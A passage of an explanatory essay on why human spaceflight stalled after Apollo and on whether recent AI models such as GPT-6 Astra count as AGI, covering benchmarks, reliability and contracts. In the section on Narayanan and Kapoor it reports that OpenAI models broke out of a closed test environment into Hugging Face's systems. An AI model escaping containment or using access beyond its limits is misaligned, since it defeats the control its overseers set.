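Explanations for the gap go beyond politics and money. Engineers often point to the difficulty of reaching Mars or the price of launching anything, and critics of NASA blame the way the agency works. The technical obstacles are good reasons why nobody has been to Mars, but they explain much less about the Moon, where six crews had already landed.

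### Why a Mars ship has to be so heavy

A rocket speeds up by throwing propellant out behind it, and until it has burned that propellant it has to push it along too. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the resulting formula in 1903. It is now called the rocket equation:

*m₀* = *m₁* × e^(Δ*v*/*vₑ*)

Here *m₀* is the ship's mass before the engine fires, *m₁* is its mass afterwards, *vₑ* is the exhaust speed, and e is about 2.718. Δ*v*, or delta-v, is the change in speed the engine has to produce. Because delta-v is in the exponent, each extra kilometre per second multiplies the starting mass by the same factor. Hydrogen and oxygen, the best chemical propellants in common use, give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km per second, so each extra kilometre per second of delta-v makes the ship about 25 per cent heavier at the start.

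For realistic numbers, this example uses a ship that Boeing designed for NASA in 1968. According to *Humans to Mars*, its crew section weighed 140.5 tons, including living quarters for six, a lander and a capsule for the return to Earth. Suppose the crew leave the 50.5-ton lander at Mars and bring the other 90 tons home, burning hydrogen and oxygen and taking the route that needs the least energy. The calculation starts with the last burn and works backwards, because the propellant for that burn is cargo during the earlier ones.

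| Burn | Delta-v | Mass after the burn | Multiplied by | Mass before the burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Mars orbit for Earth | 2.1 km/s | 90 tons | 1.59 | 144 tons |
| Entering Mars orbit, with the lander | 2.1 km/s | 194 tons | 1.59 | 309 tons |
| Leaving Earth orbit | 3.6 km/s | 309 tons | 2.23 | 689 tons |

The ship therefore needs about 690 tons in Earth orbit, not counting its tanks and engines. If those weigh a tenth as much as the propellant, and the crew drop each set after use, the total is about 870 tons. One Saturn V launched everything an Apollo crew needed. This ship would need seven to nine, depending on which figure one uses for the rocket's capacity.

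The 690 tons is for the slowest and easiest trip. Adding 1 km per second to each burn, as a faster trip might require, raises it to about 1,270 tons. Boeing's ship would have weighed 1,000 to 2,000 tons depending on the launch year, even though its nuclear engines had nearly twice the exhaust speed of chemical ones. Boeing mostly chose fast trips of 460 to 680 days, and only one of its fifteen launch opportunities used the slow, 900-day route. Braking in the Martian air, or making the return propellant on Mars as Mars Direct proposed, would greatly reduce the mass, but nobody has tried either with a ship large enough for a crew.

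The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*, a summary of a July 2026 study of launch costs, says that once a spacecraft is in orbit, reaching the Moon and reaching Mars take similar amounts of energy. This is roughly right for leaving orbit, which takes a speed increase of about 3.1 km per second for the Moon and 3.6 for Mars. But the comparison leaves out stopping at Mars, coming back, and the weight of everything a crew needs for two or three years.

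### Life support, radiation and landing

An astronaut uses 7.88 kg of oxygen, water and air-cleaning chemicals a day, including the containers, if the ship recycles nothing. This figure comes from *The Impact of Lower Launch Cost on Space Life Support*, a study by Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center. At that rate, three people on Apollo's longest mission would have needed about 300 kg. Six people on a 900-day Mars trip would need nearly 43 tonnes, plus about 10 tonnes of food.

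Recycling equipment like the space station's would weigh only about 800 kg for six people, not counting spares, power and cooling. But it has been less reliable than engineers expected. The station has to keep two or three spares of its replaceable units on board, and a Mars crew could not send for more. Jones argues that launches are now cheap enough to make carrying supplies less expensive than recycling, even for Mars. He may be right about the cost, but by the example's figures, each ton carried to Mars orbit requires about 3.5 tons in Earth orbit.

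Engineers knew about these supply problems in the 1960s but had much less information about radiation. *Mars' Surface Radiation Environment Measured with the Mars Science Laboratory's Curiosity Rover* (Hassler, Zeitlin and colleagues, 2013) reports the first 300 days of readings on the ground from a detector on NASA's Curiosity rover. The average dose from cosmic rays was 0.64 millisieverts a day. The paper estimates a total dose of about 1.01 sieverts for a trip with 180 days of travel each way and 500 days on the surface, with roughly two-thirds of it received during the flights. Southwest Research Institute's *SwRI-led team calculates the radiation exposure associated with a trip to Mars* (2013) compares the dose in flight to a whole-body CT scan every five or six days.

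By a common rule of thumb, 1 sievert raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by about five percentage points. Many volunteers would probably accept that risk. Solar storms are harder to plan for, because they are unpredictable and the rover took its readings during an unusually weak solar cycle. Past storms, including one in August 1972, between the last two Apollo flights, were several orders of magnitude more intense than anything the rover recorded. On Mars a crew could shelter under about three metres of soil, beyond which extra depth adds little protection, but they would have no such shelter on the way there.

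Landing may be the hardest part. Mars has enough air to overheat an incoming spacecraft, but the air is less than 1 per cent as thick as Earth's and does little to stop it. The air slows larger spacecraft even less, because doubling every dimension of a capsule multiplies its mass by about eight but the area that meets the air by only four. In 1968 North American Rockwell, which built the Apollo capsule, designed Mars landers ranging from 33 tons, for two people staying four days, to 54.5 tons, for four people staying thirty days. They would have slowed down with a heat shield, then a parachute, then a large balloon-like brake, and finally a rocket engine. Nobody has landed anything close to that weight on Mars, where the heaviest rovers weigh about a tonne.

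North American Rockwell nevertheless expected a landing in 1982 and put the cost of developing its lander at $4.1 billion. These estimates may have been far too optimistic, but nobody funded the work that would have tested them. Some of the technology for Mars was missing because officials did not want to pay for the trip it would make possible. In 1962 President Kennedy's science advisers and budget office opposed a test flight of the nuclear engine, partly because they thought the technology wasn't ready and partly because they saw the test as the start of an expensive Mars programme. In August 1967 Congress eliminated NASA's funding for a robotic Mars mission, also because it feared the mission would lead to an expensive Mars programme.

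None of these obstacles prevented a return to the Moon. The trip takes three days, the Moon has no air to complicate a landing, and Apollo had already shown that the equipment worked.

### The price of reaching orbit

The weight of a Mars ship would have mattered less if launches had cost less. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) reports that a 1996 engineering textbook called high launch costs "the greatest limiting factor" on the use and exploration of space. Jones converted the costs of about forty rockets to 2018 dollars. The table uses his figures for the Saturn V, the Shuttle's full cost, and the two Falcons in 2018. The other rows use later or narrower figures, also converted to 2018 dollars.

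| Vehicle | Cost per kg to low Earth orbit, in 2018 dollars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | $5,200 | One launch |
| Space Shuttle, full cost | $61,700 | All programme spending, including development |
| Space Shuttle, operating cost in 1993 | About $26,000 | NASA's average for a flight, without development |
| Falcon 9 in 2018 | $2,700 | SpaceX's list price |
| Falcon 9 in 2026 | About $2,500 | SpaceX's list price |
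| Falcon Heavy in 2018 | $1,400 | SpaceX's list price |
| Space Launch System | About $21,000 | One rocket at $2.5 billion, without development, carrying about 95 tonnes |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Roberts warns in *Space Launch to Low Earth Orbit* that people define "launch cost" in different ways, and that figures for older rockets may include development. Jones took the Saturn V's cost from a news article and assumed it could lift 140 tonnes. *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion* (2021) assumes 108 tons and gets $6,300 in 2015 dollars, or about $6,700 in 2018 dollars.

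The Falcon 9 figures understate what most customers pay. The 2026 list price is $74 million for up to 5.5 tonnes to a high transfer orbit, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX's Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites*. SpaceX's *Capabilities & Services* gives a maximum load of about 22 tonnes to low orbit, but this assumes that SpaceX discards the whole rocket. The rocket carries less when SpaceX recovers the booster, as it normally does. Falcon 9 can send only about 4 tonnes towards Mars.

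Even allowing for large errors, the Shuttle cost several times as much per kilogram as the Saturn V, and SpaceX's rockets cost less than either. The economists Alessio Terzi and Francesco Nicoli found a similar pattern in their July 2026 study of 4,405 launches worldwide. According to the University of Cambridge, the average cost per kilogram fell from over $87,000 in 1960 to around $20,000 by the early 1970s, stayed there until the early 1990s, and was $3,868 in 2025.

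The government objected to the total cost of a lunar programme, which included spacecraft, factories and thousands of staff as well as launches. This history does not support the claim that launch prices ended lunar exploration, because NASA gave up the Moon while it had the cheapest large rocket, per kilogram, that any Western country would fly for about forty years.

Launch price matters more for the Shuttle years. Launching the 870-ton ship in the example would cost about $4.5 billion at the Saturn V's rate and $54 billion at the Shuttle's full cost, or $23 billion at its operating cost. A Mars expedition proposed in the 1980s, with the Shuttle as the only way to launch it, therefore faced a very large transport bill. At Falcon Heavy's list price, launching the ship would cost about $1.2 billion, which is little compared with the cost of designing it.

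Launch prices fell sharply from 2010, but the first crew to leave Earth orbit again flew in 2026 on the Space Launch System, which costs about four times as much per kilogram as the Saturn V did. Price was therefore probably not the main barrier, since a fall this large should otherwise have brought exploration back on cheap rockets. The cheaper rockets may still matter for later missions, because NASA is relying on commercial ones to launch its lunar landers.

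The response was weak partly because launching is often a small part of a mission's cost. *The Crisis in Astrophysics and Planetary Science* (2016) puts it at about 25 per cent for science missions, so cutting launch prices by four-fifths saves a fifth of the total. Even free launches would not save enough to pay for a second mission of the same size. Jones replies that expensive launches also make spacecraft expensive, because designers spend heavily to save every kilogram. With cheap launches, they could use heavier and simpler parts.

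NASA had gained little from this by 2024. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) describes an analysis of 88 uncrewed NASA missions since 1996, in which the inflation-adjusted launch cost per kilogram rose by nearly 3 per cent a year and averaged $152,000. That average is far above the figures in the table, partly because the analysis divides the cost by the spacecraft's mass rather than the rocket's maximum payload. The cost of carrying cargo to the space station also fell much less than list prices did. Jones estimates a drop from $105,800 to $25,000 per kilogram, a factor of four instead of twenty, because the Falcon 9 needs a capsule to deliver its cargo.

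Forecasts of much cheaper launches have a poor record. According to *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion*, most experts in the early 1970s expected a price of $2,200 per kilogram (in 2015 dollars) within a few years, and some expected $400 to $600 by the 1980s. In 2016 Elon Musk was aiming for $10 a pound, or $22 per kilogram, by 2025. Terzi and Nicoli now project $273 per kilogram by 2040. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), a proposal for data centres in orbit, suggests less than $200 by about 2035 if SpaceX launches Starship about 180 times a year.

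Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, and SpaceX cut that flight from ten hours to three after an engine failed (KERA News, *SpaceX's Starship launches on first orbital mission from Texas*, 2026). The low prices depend on reusing both the booster and the upper stage. The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026) reports that SpaceX has flown a recovered booster a second time, but it has not yet reflown an upper stage.

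### Whether robots made crews unnecessary

The White House budget staff argued in 1969 that no crewed project could return as much for its cost as robotic spacecraft. Since then, robots have done much of the work von Braun planned for his Mars crew. They have mapped the planet, tested its soil, looked for signs of life, and measured the radiation that future crews would face.

Robots are cheaper mainly because they need no supplies and don't have to come back. In the example, sending only the 50.5-ton lander to Mars orbit, one way and without a crew, would take about 180 tons in Earth orbit instead of 690. A rover weighs far less than the lander. Curiosity cost about $2.5 billion, so the money spent on Apollo, adjusted for inflation, would have paid for about ninety similar rover missions.

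People who favour crews reply that astronauts get far more done in a day. Apollo 17's crew drove about 36 km in three days, while the Mars rover Opportunity took nine years to cover that distance. Apollo crews brought back 382 kg of rock and soil, compared with about 4 kg in total from the five robotic missions that have returned lunar samples, three Soviet and two Chinese. Harrison Schmitt, the geologist on Apollo 17, noticed a patch of orange soil, recognised that it might be important, and dug a trench through it within minutes.

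The search for life on Mars is another example. Hassler and colleagues estimate that a drill would have to go down about a metre to reach radiation-resistant microbes that might still be viable, but Curiosity's drill reaches only a few centimetres. A crew could bring a larger drill and move it when it hit rock, but they would also bring microbes that might confuse the results. Engineers could instead put a longer drill on a robot.

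Astronauts get more research done per day than robots, but robots get more done per dollar, at least for work that can wait. Counting samples can't settle which is better because it leaves out cost. When research was the only goal, governments had good reason to choose robots.

Explaining the gap by better robots, however, assumes that people went to the Moon for science. Kennedy chose the Moon to beat the Soviet Union, and Congress paid for Apollo for the same reason. Congress did not simply move the money to robots, since its 1967 cuts hit a robotic Mars mission too. Crews also kept flying in low Earth orbit, even though uncrewed satellites were taking over most of the useful work there too. Better robots mattered because they left supporters of lunar flights without a convincing second reason once the race was over.

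### Whether NASA's own habits were to blame

Some critics think NASA had enough money for exploration after Apollo but was badly organised to use it. They point first to its fixed costs. Launching the Shuttle took 10,000 contractors and 1,000 civil servants, according to a 1993 paper that Jones quotes. These workers, together with the staff who ran the missions and trained the crews, accounted for a third of the Shuttle's operating costs, and NASA had to pay most of them no matter how often the Shuttle flew.

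NASA also had little reason to cut those jobs, because Congress liked them. A 2017 report from the US Air Force's Air University argued that an agency whose support depends on jobs in congressional districts has an incentive to keep its costs up. Jones makes a similar point about United Launch Alliance, the company that then launched most American government satellites. It relied on hundreds of subcontractors around the country, whereas SpaceX made most of its parts itself, largely in one place. NASA used its cost model to estimate that developing the Falcon 9 in the traditional way would have cost about $1.4 billion, compared with an estimated $443 million for SpaceX.

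Terzi thinks the same was true outside the United States. He says in *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960* that countries used their own rockets "no matter the cost" during the Cold War. He and Nicoli found that each doubling of the total mass launched cut costs by about 17 per cent before 1989 and 44 per cent afterwards.

Another complaint is that NASA became too cautious. In 1968 it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on only the third flight of the Saturn V. After the Challenger accident, the Shuttle did not fly for 32 months, and more than three years passed between the first flight of the Space Launch System and Artemis II. During planning in 1989, the White House's wish for "seven out and seven back" raised the cost of a Mars expedition that did not yet have funding.

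Finally, critics object to the order of the steps in NASA's plans. The 1969 and 1989 plans both left Mars until last, so a Mars mission had to wait for a shuttle, a station and a lunar base. The Shuttle and the station used up the money meant for the later steps. Mars Direct, a proposal that was never carried out, skipped the station and the lunar base.

Most of these criticisms of NASA's contracting have good replies. Apollo also employed contractors all over the country, mostly on terms that covered their costs, and it met its deadline. Spreading the work may waste money, but it also helps protect programmes from cancellation. Orion survived the end of Constellation in 2010 partly because members of Congress wanted to protect jobs in their states. A cheaper programme with all its workers in one district might have had no defenders.

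The argument that NASA was too cautious is also weaker than it seems. Schedule pressure, not excessive caution, preceded the Challenger accident, and the long delay followed it. A less careful agency might have flown sooner, or it might have lost more crews and ended human spaceflight altogether.

Even the savings from commercial contracts are disputed. Ravi Margasahayam, a NASA engineer speaking as a private citizen, said in 2016 that his cost per pound had gone up when SpaceX replaced the Shuttle. Jones answers that Margasahayam used $500 million for a Shuttle flight when the full cost was about $1.5 billion, and that he counted what one SpaceX capsule had carried instead of what it could carry, though capsules do fly partly empty. NASA had also told Congress in 2011 that commercial deliveries would cost about $26,800 a pound, against $21,300 on the Shuttle, but Jones objects that this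 Shuttle figure leaves out half the cost of each flight. SpaceX is clearly cheaper for launching satellites, but whether it is cheaper for supplying the station depends on which Shuttle costs are included and whether cargo is measured by capacity or by actual load.

The institutional argument works best for the years after 1972, when NASA spent about half its budget on human spaceflight but sent nobody past low Earth orbit. It explains much less well why Apollo ended, since the same agency, with many of the same contractors, had just made the landings. The Soviet Union, which organised its space programme quite differently, also gave up on the Moon.

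### How the explanations fit together

Some of these explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. The end of the race best explains why the United States stopped, while the lack of customers and the cost of the Shuttle and station help explain why it took so long to start again. Other explanations do conflict. If high launch prices had ended Apollo, for example, the end of the race would matter much less, but the Saturn V's low cost per kilogram is evidence against the price explanation.

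| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened | Whether it competes or combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The race with the Soviet Union ended | Spending falls once the United States is ahead, and a new rival revives it | Spending fell from 1966, as fear of the Soviet Union faded; China's plans have not brought back Apollo's budgets | Best explanation of the stop; combines with most of the others |
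| The public would not pay | Funding rises and falls with support in polls | Apollo began without majority support; NASA's share of spending later fell while support rose | Competes with the race as the main cause; combines with it as a reason why stopping was easy |
| Nobody could earn money from lunar flights | Flights end when the government stops paying, while satellites continue | Both happened | Combines with the race; explains the length of the gap, not its start |
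| Mars is too difficult | Crews keep going to the Moon but do not reach Mars | Crews stopped going to the Moon as well | Explains only Mars; combines with politics, which also held back the research |
| Launches cost too much | Exploration stops when prices rise and resumes on cheap rockets | It stopped while the Saturn V was cheap per kilogram, and resumed on an expensive rocket | Competes with the race over why Apollo ended; combines with NASA's habits in the Shuttle years |
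| Robots took over the science | Crews stop flying wherever robots can do the research | Crews stopped going to the Moon but continued in low Earth orbit | Combines with the race, by removing a second reason to go |
| NASA spent its money badly | Large budgets produce little exploration, and new methods produce more | NASA spent heavily without leaving low Earth orbit; commercial contracts cut launch prices but have not yet produced a crewed landing | Combines with the lack of customers; explains the failed restarts better than the stop |

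## What a first success proves, and the claims that AGI has been achieved

Apollo 11 proved that people could land on the Moon and return alive, but not that anyone would keep paying for such trips. Since 2025, several prominent people have said that AGI has been achieved. They rely mostly on first successes, such as a record test score or the solution of an old mathematical problem. How much these prove depends on how often the system succeeds, how much each success costs, counting failed attempts, and how much other work the system can do.

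### How reliability falls over a long task

A first success shows that the chance of succeeding is above zero, but it shows very little about how far above. Even Apollo's record of six landings in seven attempts leaves its reliability quite uncertain, because a system that worked only 70 per cent of the time would do at least that well about one time in three.

Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the system gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps fail independently, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this is about 0.37, so a system that gets 99 per cent of steps right still fails nearly two-thirds of its hundred-step tasks.

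| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula underestimates how often a system that checks its own work will succeed. A system with a 99 per cent success rate per step that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes performs like one with 99.9 per cent, and finishes 90 per cent of hundred-step tasks. But a successful demonstration may have taken a company several attempts, and a customer usually needs the first one to work.

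METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures reliability with a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In late 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If the model had been equally likely to fail in every minute of work, the second figure would have been about 93 minutes. The much lower figure suggests that the model failed some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length. The 50 per cent estimate was also very uncertain, with a range from under two hours to more than twenty. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but any time horizon quoted for them still needs to include the success rate.

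### One model with two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Much of the argument about whether it is AGI concerns the ARC-AGI-3 test, which puts an AI model into unfamiliar games without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* a best score of 62.7 per cent under one harness and 99.9 per cent under another.

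A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves, and it condenses long histories so that the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra under both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs are for a complete run of the test, rounded to the nearest $100:

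| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

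The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher in OpenAI's adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. The adapter was also cheaper at every level of reasoning effort.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol's official score was 7.8 per cent. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9 per cent with that score, which greatly exaggerated the improvement because the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web admitted making that comparison.

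The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the dispute over the Sol result. OpenAI argued that every test measures the technical set-up as well as the model, and ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison between companies needs the same set-up for all. Both arguments are reasonable. Customers use Astra with OpenAI's software, so the higher score is a better guide to how Astra would do on similar games. The Standard harness is arguably harder on a model than the test was on people, who could remember their reasoning from the previous move. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness.

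The adapter results also show that Astra learns efficiently. At maximum effort it needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. The human figures came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not chosen for puzzle skill. Before the test's launch, ARC Prize expected people to keep an advantage on this measure. But every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, so even a nearly perfect score is weak evidence of how Astra would do at work where the goal is unclear or the rules change. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress and says it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

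### What a solved problem costs

A first success is easier to tell from regular success in mathematics, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes AI's recent mathematical results in *About FrontierMath* (2026) as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. But anyone who hears only about the successes can't tell how many attempts failed.

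Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom built a test to find out. Bloom keeps a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician. For the test, he chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he thought were difficult and important. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The model had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

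Epoch tested five models. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four solved none. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, so Astra's cost per solved problem was about $10,000.

Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different arrangements of the software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
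|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or over $44,000 for each problem solved, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Most of the unsolved problems had two to five attempts each. Astra "can solve" both problem 74 and problem 571, but it solved 74 every time and 571 once in three tries.

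The test may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Epoch's low score also went out of date quickly. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

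The October solutions are further evidence of what AI can do, but they don't show how often it succeeds under a fixed budget. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), who introduced the test in *FrontierMath Erdős*, made the same complaint about earlier results, which they said "fall short of a systematic study of AI capabilities". Unless a company reports how many attempts failed, outsiders can't work out its cost per success.

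### Who has said that AGI exists

OpenAI previewed a model called o3 in December 2024. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, reported that the model's benchmark results immediately led some people to ask whether the company had achieved AGI. After OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, called o3 a "jagged AGI", meaning it was very good at some things and poor at others.

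In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues made a more formal case in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, in a paper titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they judged AI by three levels of increasingly demanding evidence, as people judge one another. The first level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. They concluded that the best language models had already reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence does not require the third. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they call this conclusion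 "straightforward" once people set aside certain confusions and human-centred biases.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply, objects that they move from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if the two meant the same. The objection has some force. A person can be generally intelligent without being good at most jobs, and many definitions of AGI concern jobs. Also, an olympiad medal reflects a single performance, whereas most work requires steady results over months.

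The best-known claim came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. He told reporters that people might later decide AGI had arrived at about this time, and that "it might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him making a stronger claim, "For me personally, I do think we're there." In Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman also calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

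Brockman was giving a personal opinion. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" at best, and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, a report carried by Formosa Deportiva.

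People in this debate use at least four different standards:

| Standard for AGI | Who has used it | What would show that a system meets it |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | OpenAI's Charter, since 2018 | Results in most kinds of paid work |
| Learning any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person does | ARC Prize | Tests of learning across the whole range of human skills |
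| Competence across many fields, up to expert level | Chen and colleagues | Conversation, examinations and competitions |
| The ability to generate about $100 billion in total profits | Reportedly, Microsoft and OpenAI in a 2023 agreement | Profits, or a convincing forecast of them |

Astra's published scores do not establish that it meets OpenAI's standard. Business Standard reports scores of 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on automating work with several steps. A system that fails more than half the tasks on the last test would be hard to describe as outperforming people at most paid work. However, the scores don't prove that Astra falls short, since they don't show how well people would do on the same tasks. Astra meets the standard of Chen and colleagues much more easily, because they thought earlier, weaker models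 already met it.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the argument over definitions misses the point. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2025 during the debate about o3, they compare AGI with the first atomic bomb. They call the bomb a milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and because it changed the world almost immediately. They expect neither to be true of AGI. The Moon landing falls between the two cases. Everyone could see that the United States had succeeded, but the landing had much less immediate effect on the world, and the programme ended three and a half years later.

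They divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a problem with each. Some, like the one in OpenAI's Charter, concern AI's effect on the world. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people, so laboratory tests of the model can't answer the question. Other definitions concern how a system works inside, such as whether it really understands causes, and this is very hard to observe. The most common kind relies on behaviour in tests, which encourages companies to build systems that do well on the tests but aren't necessarily useful.

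Narayanan and Kapoor use chess to illustrate the last problem. They imagine a much better version of o3 that can search the web and run any program it finds. It would play chess better than any human by downloading a chess engine. It might meet several definitions of AGI this way and still fail badly at many ordinary jobs.

They also expect economic effects to arrive slowly even after a real advance, because companies have to build products, train staff, reorganise work and adapt to new laws. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. If this view is right, a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no particular reason to act, and people can judge only in retrospect which system counted as AGI. Brockman partly agrees. He told Forlini (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026) that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not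 in the single big moment he once expected.

Some of their evidence is now weaker. In 2025 they pointed out that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, a task people find simple. By September 2026, OpenAI had a video of Astra booking a tennis court while it formatted a legal contract. A company video doesn't establish how often Astra succeeds, but it makes the travel example less persuasive. They also thought that a system like o3 could not acquire new skills from experience without further training. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that it can learn unfamiliar games as it plays, at least within a single session.

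Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about danger faces a more serious objection. They distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow it to do. On this view, people can stay in control of a system however capable it is, because they can always choose to limit its power. But in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing them and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had chosen to limit the models' power, and the limits failed. This shows that greater capability can make limits harder to enforce. It doesn't prove that control becomes impossible at some level of capability, and engineers can build stronger limits.

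They make one important exception for AI that can improve itself without much human help, because progress might then speed up suddenly, and they want early warning of that. But they note that a system could meet a definition of AGI long before it could do this, or long after.

### Contracts that depended on AGI

For nearly seven years, a declaration of AGI would have had at least one definite consequence, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this unusual condition in the partnership the two companies began in 2019.

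The Charter's definition was too vague to decide who owned what. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test the year before. OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This was easier to measure, but it had little to do with what most people mean by general intelligence. Because profits depend on sales and on competitors' prices, a narrow product could meet the test and a very capable system could fail it.

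OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The revenue-sharing agreement would also end when the panel verified AGI.

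OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in force. If so, Brockman's remarks in September cost neither company anything. A year earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI could have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

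Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have included a similar condition. In February 2026, The Information reported that $35 billion of the $50 billion would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or going public, according to The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. Reuters could not confirm this. The published contract includes a milestone that could force Amazon to pay within five business days, but the companies blacked out its definition, according to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*. Altman suggested that the milestone was not AGI, saying "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached."

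Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by 31 July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The payment is not evidence that OpenAI reached any milestone, because the contract also let Amazon buy the remaining shares whenever it wished.

### Deep Blue and Watson

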